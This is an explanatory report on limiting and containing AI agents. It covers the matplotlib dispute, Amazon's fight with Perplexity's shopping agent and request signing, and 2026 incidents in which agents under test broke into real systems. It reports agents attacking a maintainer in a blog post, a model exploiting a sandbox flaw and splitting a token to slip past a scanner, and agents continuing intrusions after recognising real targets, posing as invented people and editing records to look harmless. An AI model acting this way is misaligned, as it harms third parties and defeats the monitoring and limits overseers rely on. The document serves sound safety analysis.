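If the agent did delete messages, she may have been able to restore them. Gmail, for example, normally keeps deleted mail in the Trash for 30 days, a form of soft delete. In Google Workspace, an administrator can usually recover messages for another 25 days after that. An operator can preserve the 30-day period by giving the agent a Gmail API scope that lets it move messages to the Trash but not erase them immediately. The broadest scope allows both.

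Yue's experience also shows that an operator needs a way to stop an agent without its cooperation. Likewise, the ten-minute hold is useful only if the operator can freeze the queue directly instead of asking the agent to stop sending.

Withholding permission to delete can have side effects. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies of agents, describes an agent that was trying to keep information confidential but had no tool for deleting email. It disabled its email client without properly checking whether the information was gone. Disabling a client normally leaves the messages on the mail server. Even a delete tool would have removed only the copy in that mailbox, and anyone already emailed the information would still have had it.

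## Public posts and the matplotlib dispute

A public post can spread further than an email because any reader, search engine or archive can copy it. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the popular Python charting library matplotlib. Shambaugh had rejected the agent's code. The agent's operator later said they had neither ordered the article nor read it before it went online.

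### The rejected code and the article

matplotlib's developers work on GitHub, where outsiders propose changes through pull requests. A maintainer can merge a pull request into the project or close it. The agent's pull request swapped one function for a faster one in three places. By the agent's own measurements, this cut the time for the operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

Shambaugh closed the pull request because the task was for human contributors. Willison (2026) notes that it was labelled "Good first issue", which marks easy tasks for newcomers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh explains that he spent longer describing and measuring the problem than the fix would have taken, so that a beginner could learn from it. matplotlib also requires a human to be involved in any new code. The maintainers later decided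 that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have merged the change from anyone.

The agent listed its next steps in *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), its own summary of the episode. It searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub and found that matplotlib had merged a change of his with a 25% gain. It wrote a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy and insecurity, published it through GitHub Pages (GitHub's web hosting service), and linked to it in a comment under the closed pull request. The first link was wrong, so the agent deleted that comment and posted another.

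The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) quotes Shambaugh's complaint that the agent's article presented invented details as fact and speculated about his motives. An apology appeared on the agent's blog on 11 February, the same day as the article.

### What the operator told the agent

The operator came forward anonymously after leaving the agent running for six more days. The Shamblog reproduces their statement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. This setup protected the operator's personal data, but the agent could still publish whatever it wrote about other people.

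The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to blog about its work so that they could follow along without getting messages. When the agent mentioned a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They say they supervised it with replies of five to ten words, and that after the article drew complaints, they told it only to act more professionally.

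The agent also had a personality file called SOUL.md, which contained instructions to have strong opinions and support free speech, as well as the line "Don't stand down". The file included the rule "Don't be an asshole", but nothing in it required the agent to get approval before publishing something about a person.

In one sentence of their statement, read literally, the operator admits telling the agent what to say. In the sentences just before and after it, the operator denies any involvement, so they probably left out a "not".

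Outsiders can't check most of this. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator deleted the virtual machine and server when shutting the agent down, so the remaining evidence is mainly its public activity on GitHub. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person posed as an agent.

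According to the Shamblog's reconstruction of that activity, the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could have sent an instruction at any time. The agent and the operator also published largely matching copies of SOUL.md, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the operator could upload to the agent's blog.

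It is also unclear who wrote the combative lines in the file, since the agent could edit it. The operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" appeared. If the agent added that line, checking the file once during setup would not have been enough.

The answer greatly affects how much blame the operator deserves, but it matters less for containment because, even by the operator's own account, the agent had standing permission to publish.

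### Who could stop the article or remove it

Several parties could have limited the damage, but only the operator and GitHub could have removed the article from the blog:

| Party | Before publication | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Withhold the right to publish, or read drafts first | Delete the article and publish a correction |
| GitHub, which hosted both the code and the blog | Refuse or suspend the account | Remove the comment, the article or the whole account |
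| matplotlib's maintainers | Bar the account from their project | Hide or delete the comment with the link |
| Search engines | Nothing | Drop the article from their results |
| Archives | Nothing | Delete their own copies |

Each party can act only on its own system. A search engine that drops the article doesn't remove it from the blog, and GitHub can't delete a copy that an archive or a reader has saved.

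GitHub could have done more here than a host usually can. *About MJ Rathbun* describes GitHub and the website as the agent's main channels and mentions no public social media profiles, so GitHub could have shut down both channels. An agent with accounts on several services could have republished the article on another one.

Accounts conflict on whether anyone took the article down. The Register found it gone and couldn't establish whether the agent, the operator or GitHub had removed it. Shambaugh later wrote that it had not come down after the apology. The Register could still open the commit, the saved change that had added the article to the site. Deleting a page from a site like this leaves the text in the repository's history. The owner can rewrite that history, but GitHub warns in its documentation that the old version may survive in other people's copies and in cached pages.

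Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online as a public record. After the operator deleted the server, that account was the best remaining evidence.

### Rate limits, contributor restrictions and bot labels

Platforms set most posting limits to stop spam. GitHub generally limits API requests that create content to 80 a minute and 500 an hour. The agent needed one upload for the article and two comments, including the one with the wrong link. Discourse, a widely used forum program, by default allows new accounts three new topics and ten replies on their first day, and the article would have fit within that limit too.

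Even a cap of one post a day would have let the article through, unless the agent had already posted that day. The cap might have made matters worse by delaying the apology, since the article, the *Two Hours of War* summary and the apology all date from 11 February. Like Google's email cap, a posting cap would apply per account, so it would do little against the threat that worries Shambaugh most, one person running a hundred agents.

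GitHub lets maintainers temporarily block comments and pull requests from accounts less than a day old, or from everyone who hasn't contributed before. The second setting would probably have kept the agent out of matplotlib's discussions, but it would also have excluded the newcomers for whom Shambaugh had prepared the task. Neither setting affects what an agent publishes on its own blog. Blocking a single account doesn't either, and some agents tested in 2026 used false identities to pressure a maintainer.

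Automation labels address a different problem. GitHub puts a "bot" label on apps that developers register with it, but not automatically on machine accounts, which are ordinary user accounts that software operates. Shambaugh didn't need a label because he had already recognised the agent and closed its pull request for that reason. Without one, readers of the article could have mistaken the attack for the work of an angry colleague.

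A label also doesn't identify the operator. GitHub told The Register that whoever sets up a machine account must provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account does. GitHub didn't specify whether that person must answer inquiries, and The Register got no reply from the agent's address. Until the operator chose to come forward, Shambaugh could ask only the agent for a correction.

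He could have complained to GitHub, which forbids harassment. A moderator would have had to decide whether a harsh article about a real decision was harassment or criticism. US law generally doesn't hold platforms liable for their users' defamatory posts, so GitHub would have faced little legal pressure to decide quickly.

### Deleting a post and retracting it

Deleting a post removes one copy of the text. Retracting it means telling readers that the publisher no longer stands behind it, ideally with an explanation of what was wrong.

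Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article about the dispute with quotes attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. It took the article down and later admitted that the quotes came from an AI tool. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* reproduces the beginning of the retraction notice, in which Ars said the article didn't meet its standards. Shambaugh asked Ars to restore the full text and give the specific reason for the retraction, because the vague notice had already led some readers to conclude, wrongly, that the story of the attack itself was false.

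The agent's apology was at best a partial retraction. According to The Register, it acknowledged a breach of matplotlib's code of conduct. That concerns the agent's behaviour, but a reader who believed the charge of hypocrisy needed to learn why Shambaugh had reserved the task for beginners. The reader would also have had to see the apology.

Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. The estimate is informal and probably includes people whom the article hadn't misled. For instance, one Slashdot commenter argued that the project had no valid reason to reject the code, which someone could believe after reading both sides. But removing the article wouldn't correct readers who had already accepted its false claims.

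Shambaugh's first post, which he spent hours drafting on the day of the attack, reached some of them. He believes it has worked for now. He points out that he was unusually well prepared, since he had time to write it and already knew how OpenClaw agents behaved.

### OpenAI's model and pull request 287

A post can also do harm by revealing something true. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The internal model found a significant improvement.

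OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit a pull request on GitHub. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but after an hour the model found a vulnerability and opened pull request 287. Earlier models had given up on that step.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but closed pull requests stay visible, and other participants had already read it. Six later record submissions cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The other participants benefited, and nobody's reputation suffered. But if the method had been a trade secret, OpenAI could not have undone the disclosure.

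After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. The company built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user if the model seems to be getting around a constraint. Checking actions one at a time had failed in another incident, where the model split an access token in two to get it past a scanner and then rejoined the pieces.

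OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier sessions with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the missed actions to be low severity and restored limited access. OpenAI published no detection rates, and the model may not have attempted the same actions in the replay, so the test gives only a rough idea of how well the monitor works.

Such a monitor would have had good reason to stop pull request 287, which broke an explicit instruction. The article about Shambaugh is a harder case, because MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to blog, respond to maintainers and not ask first, so it had hardly any constraint to get around. To stop it from publishing the article, the monitor would have needed a separate rule about attacks on named people and a way to distinguish them from fair criticism.

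### Publishing only from approved drafts

An operator can instead apply the draft-only rule for email to public posts, so that the agent writes them and a person publishes them. For a blog on GitHub Pages, the operator could own the repository and personally merge the posts the agent proposes. The agent must not have administrator rights, because it could use them to remove the requirement that the operator merge each post. The rule must also cover comments, or the agent could paste the whole article under the pull request.

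Requiring approval delays posts, which matters most for agents that people set up to work unattended. MJ Rathbun worked through the night, when its operator may have been asleep. If the operator reads drafts once a day, a post can wait up to 24 hours, but that delay matters little for a blog about bug fixes. This operator wanted the blog to see what the agent was doing, and a private log would have shown that without any delay or need for approval.

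Replies to maintainers are more urgent, because a volunteer who asks about a pull request may move on before the answer arrives. As with email, the operator could hold only the risky messages, in this case any free text about a person, and let test results in a fixed format go out immediately.

Requiring the operator to approve each draft helps only if the operator reads it. MJ Rathbun's operator had already told the agent to stop asking about comments, and might have approved the article unread. If the operator wanted the attack published, as Shambaugh thinks possible, the rule would not have prevented it, and only GitHub could have kept the article off the blog.

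## Amazon's attempt to keep out Perplexity's shopping agent

Any third party can refuse to deal with an agent at all, as GitHub could have done by suspending MJ Rathbun's account. Refusal is the bluntest limit available, but it leaves nothing to reverse, such as an order that has to be cancelled or refunded. Since 2025, Amazon has been trying to keep out the shopping agent in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Amazon has had trouble recognising the agent and finding a law that bars it from the site.

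### How Comet shops at Amazon

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer, like Google Chrome, and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. The federal appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) describes how the Assistant works. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser then requests the next page from Amazon, as it would if the user had clicked.

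This arrangement makes it hard to say who operates the agent. The user sets the task, while Perplexity's servers work out the steps. Much of the lawsuit has been about whether the user or Perplexity enters Amazon's computers.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store, and it repeated this after the launch. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon also says that the companies agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024 and that Perplexity later broke the agreement.

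### The two sides' arguments

Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) of 31 October accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued four days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025) quotes the complaint's two central demands, that Perplexity disclose when its agent is at work in the store and that it respect Amazon's right to limit what the agent does in customers' private accounts. Amazon accuses Perplexity of disguising the agent as a human user. Payments Dive reports that the suit also alleges that Perplexity keeps users from shopping for the best prices and misappropriates the benefits of Prime, Amazon's membership programme.

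Perplexity argues that an agent acting for a user has that user's rights. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone claiming that Apple has accessed Amazon's computers. On this view, the Assistant is software with no intent, and only Comet's users accessed Amazon's servers. Perplexity also called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to block agents because they can't see Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

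Amazon replies that Safari displays pages passively, whereas the Assistant navigates the store itself, under the direction of Perplexity's servers. The difference is real, but it concerns how much Perplexity controls and doesn't explain why a customer may not have help with shopping. Perplexity's argument also has a gap, because the customer's permission doesn't settle whether the store has to agree. A physical shop can turn away a friend whom a customer has asked to shop for them.

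### An injunction that never took hold

On 9 March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a district judge in California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. Chesney had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call, but in her order she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concludes that if a website prohibits agents, continued access may be illegal even if the user has allowed it.

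Perplexity wanted Amazon to post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the injunction turned out to be wrong. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Chesney refused because she had too little information to estimate those losses.

The judge delayed the injunction for seven days so that Perplexity could turn to the Ninth Circuit appeals court. That court suspended the injunction on 16 March, as Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported, and later extended the suspension until the end of the appeal. Given these dates, Comet apparently never had to stop shopping at Amazon.

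On 4 August, three appeals judges cancelled the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took access to mean gaining entry. The Assistant could not break the law, because "whoever" refers to a person or an organisation and the Assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions, but they never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

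They also had reason to be cautious because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking it, prosecutors might be able to charge ordinary Comet users with helping it.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that Amazon could lose customers' goodwill as a result. The judges considered a worse shopping experience a more abstract harm than those in earlier cases. They thought the extent to which users would blame the Assistant, having chosen to use it, was similarly abstract. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert listed involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

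### What the courts have left open

The judges found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so they didn't decide whether Amazon's refusal had made the access unauthorised. That makes the ruling narrower than The Indian Express suggests in calling it the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. Smith adds that the result could differ if new facts showed that Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough to gain entry itself. The ruling also leaves open whether Perplexity is liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, and Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, according to a footnote.

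Amazon asked a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to review the decision, arguing that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review in an area with little case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then amended its complaint on 21 September. The new version relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling rested on a particular account of what those servers do.

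At a hearing on 20 November, Perplexity asked Chesney to dismiss the new version. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the judge indicated at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. That claim would presumably avoid the problem Amazon had in August, because an employee testing the agent at work is not an ordinary customer.

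By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). Amazon still had to prove those claims, and as of December 2026 no court had finally decided whether a shop can use the law to keep out an agent that a customer has sent.

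### The block on Meta's Muse

Amazon can block an agent by technical means without a court order. On the evening of 20 September, it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta that can shop for its users. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a popup stating that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had accepted. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

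Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits only partly, because a delivery app offers a restaurant's food to the public, while Muse acts for one person who may already be an Amazon customer.

Amazon also says that Muse doesn't identify itself, scrapes account data and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. The agent could still do whatever the password allows, as with credential injection at a gateway.

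The popup also suggests a risk to the agent's user. Amazon's conditions bind its customers, so a customer who keeps using a banned agent on Amazon could presumably lose their account, even if the agent's vendor has broken no law.

### Why recognising an agent is difficult

A shop can refuse an agent, or give it a lower spending cap than a person, only if it knows that the request comes from an agent. The simplest clue is the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser and its version. According to Smith, the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to use a string that identified the agent. Amazon identified and blocked the Assistant at first. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string.

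A program can send any string to identify itself, so an agent can pose as Chrome and a thief's program can pose as Comet. A reliable identification scheme needs to prevent both, but current schemes prevent only the second.

### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a scheme, developed at the internet standards body IETF, that lets an agent prove which company it comes from. Take a shopping agent from a vendor at agent.example that wants to open a page at shop.example:

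1. The vendor creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key on its own servers and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard location on agent.example.
2. The agent prepares its request for the page.
3. The vendor's software signs a short text with the private key. The text includes the shop's hostname, the address of the key directory, the key's ID, the times at which the signature was created and expires, and a tag that marks it as a Web Bot Auth signature.
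4. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the directory's address, a list of what the signature covers, and the signature itself.
5. The shop, or a security company that handles its traffic, gets the public key from the directory. It can keep a copy for later requests.
6. The shop rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. It also checks that the signature hasn't expired.
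7. If everything matches, the shop knows that someone with agent.example's private key signed the request. It then applies its own policy, such as allowing the agent to browse but refusing orders above $100.

Each signed item prevents a particular kind of misuse:

| Signed item | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The shop's hostname | Sending the same signature to a different shop |
| The directory's address | Attributing the request to another vendor |
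| Creation and expiry times | Using an old signature |
| The tag | Passing off a signature made for another purpose |
| A random value, which is optional | Using the same signature twice before it expires, if the shop remembers the values it has seen |

The basic signature doesn't cover the page's path or the contents of an order, so someone who copied it could attach it to a different request at the same shop until it expired. To copy it, they would first have to get past the connection's encryption. A vendor can prevent this reuse by signing more of the request. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses the same kind of signature, signs the path and has separate tags for browsing and paying.

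The signature is also limited as proof of identity, because anyone can register a domain and publish a key there. A shop therefore still needs a list of vendors it trusts. Visa's scheme helps because Visa vets participating agents. But neither scheme shows that an agent is doing what its user wants. An agent manipulated by a malicious product description can still produce a valid signature, which is why AP2 uses separate mandates for the user's limits.

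If Perplexity put the same private key in every copy of the Comet browser, a user could extract it and sign requests from other software. Perplexity's servers could sign the requests instead, since the Assistant already contacts them for instructions. Amazon might then argue that Perplexity controls each visit more closely than it did in the case decided in August.

### What an unsigned agent looks like

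An agent that runs in the user's own browser and doesn't sign its requests looks almost exactly like the user. Its requests come from the user's home internet connection and carry the user's login cookie, and the user-agent string may name Chrome. A site can't identify the agent by the missing signature, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either.

The shop can then identify agents only by their behaviour, such as unusually regular clicks, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose agents make 10,000 of a shop's million daily visits, and a detector blocks 90% of those visits but also 1% of human visits. It would block 9,000 visits by agents and 9,900 by people. To avoid losing those customers, the shop would have to make the detector more lenient and let more agents through.

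Signing therefore helps a shop admit agents it trusts, but it doesn't help much with refusing the rest. A $100 cap for agents has the same problem, since an agent could avoid it by not signing and spend as much as a person. Vendors have little reason to sign if the result is a lower cap or a block, unless they get something in return, such as fewer security checks or reliable access. Amazon offered Perplexity nothing in return for a string identifying its agent, and the string would have let Amazon block the agent.

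### Whose interests the shop protects

Amazon has commercial reasons to keep agents out. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* puts Amazon's advertising revenue at about $68.6 billion in 2025, and an agent can skip advertisements and sponsored listings. Amazon also launched its own AI agents that year. Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, reported that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon was trying to stifle competitors to those tools. Amazon's security concerns may still be sincere, and Perplexity isn't a neutral judge of Amazon's motives because it wants people to use its browser.

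The shop's rules may be too strict for someone who runs an agent. If an agent would have found the right $60 toner cartridge at the lowest price, blocking the agent protects the shop's advertising but deprives the customer of a good purchase.

The rules may also be too loose. If the agent orders ten cartridges instead of one, the shop makes $600 in sales and has little reason to object, unless it offers free returns and would have to pay for nine cartridges to be sent back. If the cartridges are non-returnable, the shop would keep the money.

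The two sides' interests are closest on fraud. A shop that accepts a stolen card may lose both the goods and the payment, so it has good reason to stop a thief's agent, but much less reason to stop an honest agent from spending its user's money badly.

A refusal by one shop doesn't end the agent's task. Fowler's agent moved on to another site when the first one had a minimum order. An agent that Amazon turns away could do the same, and the next shop may have worse prices, no returns or no limits on agents. To prevent that, the operator has to restrict the agent to approved shops or tell it to stop when a shop refuses it. A restriction that the agent can't change is safer than an instruction.

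## Intrusions by agents under test in 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test entered the systems of organisations that knew nothing about the tests. Unlike Amazon, which knew about Perplexity's agent and could try to block it, these organisations had no chance to keep the agents out. They had never agreed to deal with an agent, so they had set no spending cap or rate limit for one. AI developers and a government testing body ran the agents and had expected them to stay away from real targets.

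In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic then searched the records of their earlier tests and found further intrusions.

### Three companies outside the exercise

Before releasing a model, developers run cyber evaluations to learn how well it can attack computers. In a common format called capture-the-flag, the model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of this kind that it ran with a partner company, Irregular. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

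Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations:

| Model | What it reached | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of production data | Anthropic reports nothing that did |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | 15 systems that ran its malicious package, then more of one security company's infrastructure | A software registry removed the package after about an hour |
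| An internal research model, in one run | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic believed the models had no internet connection during the tests. That would have been a strong limit because it works however the model behaves, but nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests began. Anthropic had also left off the classifiers and monitoring it uses for released models, to measure what the models could do without them. It says those safeguards would have blocked the intrusions.

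The prompt made the error worse by giving Claude a reason to treat any company it found as part of the exercise. It doesn't fully explain what happened, because in all four Opus 4.7 runs the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company's system was real and continued the attack anyway. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026.

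Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the open connection, but it fits Opus 4.7's decision to continue less well. Anthropic also suggests that Claude might never have gone online if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. Stating the scope would be worthwhile, though a model that continues after recognising a real target might also ignore a sentence about scope. Only the newest model stopped by itself, and Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled incidents can't show that newer models behave better.

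In the Mythos 5 case, the registry was PyPI, where Python programmers publish software for others to install. PyPI's security systems removed the package, which prevented further downloads, but by then the agent had taken credentials from a security company's malware scanner and used them to get further into that company's systems. When the agent tried and failed to obtain funds for a service it needed, it found a free alternative.

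Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The earliest had occurred in April, at least 85 days earlier. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. When it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed an intrusion.

Irregular's tests also caused a problem for a second developer, OpenAI. According to OpenAI, Irregular reported on 29 July that a misconfigured test had let OpenAI's models reach the public internet, although these models, too, had been told in their instructions that they had no access. An error at one testing company can therefore expose outsiders to several developers' agents.

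### 122 runs with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had deliberately opened the connection so that its agents could download tools and be tested under the conditions a human attacker would have. It had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

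AISI's sandbox used virtual machines to separate the agents from the institute's other systems. It worked, and no agent tried to break out, but it protected only AISI. AISI relied on the models to protect everyone else by keeping to their task. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and posed as several invented people to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Unlike Scott Shambaugh, who knew that his critic was a single agent, this maintainer faced what looked like several people.

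The maintainer refused the code, and the agent couldn't merge it without approval. Like any human approval, this safeguard could have failed if the maintainer had been tired or the invented supporters more convincing. In another instance, a member of the public suspected that code from an agent was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

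Most of the 19 actions came from one connected line of activity, so they are not 19 independent failures. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These proportions are weak evidence about ordinary use, since the safeguards were off and some of the tasks were faulty. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its scope. That may have led it to act on third-party systems, but agents also did this in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

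AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after it began. Its monitoring had flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But this was general security monitoring that looked for unusual traffic, and it might not have detected an agent that pestered a maintainer over an ordinary connection.

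A run's effects also remained after the run ended. In public messages on GitHub, one agent had offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used those accounts. AISI could shut down its own machines but needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left on the site.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In the third case, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were expected to answer such questions from published statistics, but the model didn't meet this expectation.

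The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. It then turned to another agency, Services Australia, and got into its statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

OpenAI later said that the agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records, probably mainly because the portal didn't hold any, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* explains. There are no reports that anyone stopped the agent. OpenAI's review also found activity at two state agencies, and in one case it is unclear how much of the information the agency had meant to make accessible.

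Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released on 23 November. The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. The table uses Australian time:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
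| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the delay before the email at 84 days because it counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

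### What 54 days do to an emergency stop

Many of the limits on an agent depend on someone stopping it in time. In the worst-case bound, T is the number of hours until someone does. An agent that can make ten harmful requests an hour could make ten if stopped after one hour, and 12,960 if stopped after 54 days (1,296 hours).

According to the government's documents, the breach in the Medicare case took place within about an hour, so the agent had presumably stopped long before OpenAI detected it 54 days later. A stop button would have helped only if someone had noticed the breach within that hour. Halving the detection time to 27 days would have prevented nothing. AISI shut everything down within an hour of getting an alert, but by then its agents had been active for up to three days.

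A total budget doesn't have this weakness, but an owner who doesn't expect an agent can't set one. The nearest equivalent at Services Australia was the decision about what to store on the portal. The server held no patient records, so the agent couldn't have taken any even if nobody had ever discovered the breach. The access controls that held at the Institute of Health and Welfare also worked without anyone noticing the agent.

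Slow detection can also do harm after the agent has finished. Services Australia was fixing the weakness by 14 September, 87 days after the breach. For roughly the last month of that period, OpenAI knew about it and Services Australia did not, and another agent or a criminal could have found the same way in.

Neither Services Australia nor the two companies that Anthropic reached noticed the intrusions themselves, though intrusions leave traces on the owners' machines that might have alerted them sooner. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had missed the breach.

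### Telling the owners

Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. OpenAI waited about a month, then emailed a Services Australia mailbox where the public can report security problems. Staff checked the mailbox once a day, and the email sat there for almost 36 hours.

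OpenAI attributed the month-long delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking first can spare the recipient a false alarm, but the notice was still inaccurate. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, listed credentials among the things the agent retrieved, according to IT-Online. If Services Australia had relied on the email alone, it would have had no reason to replace the credentials for another 18 days.

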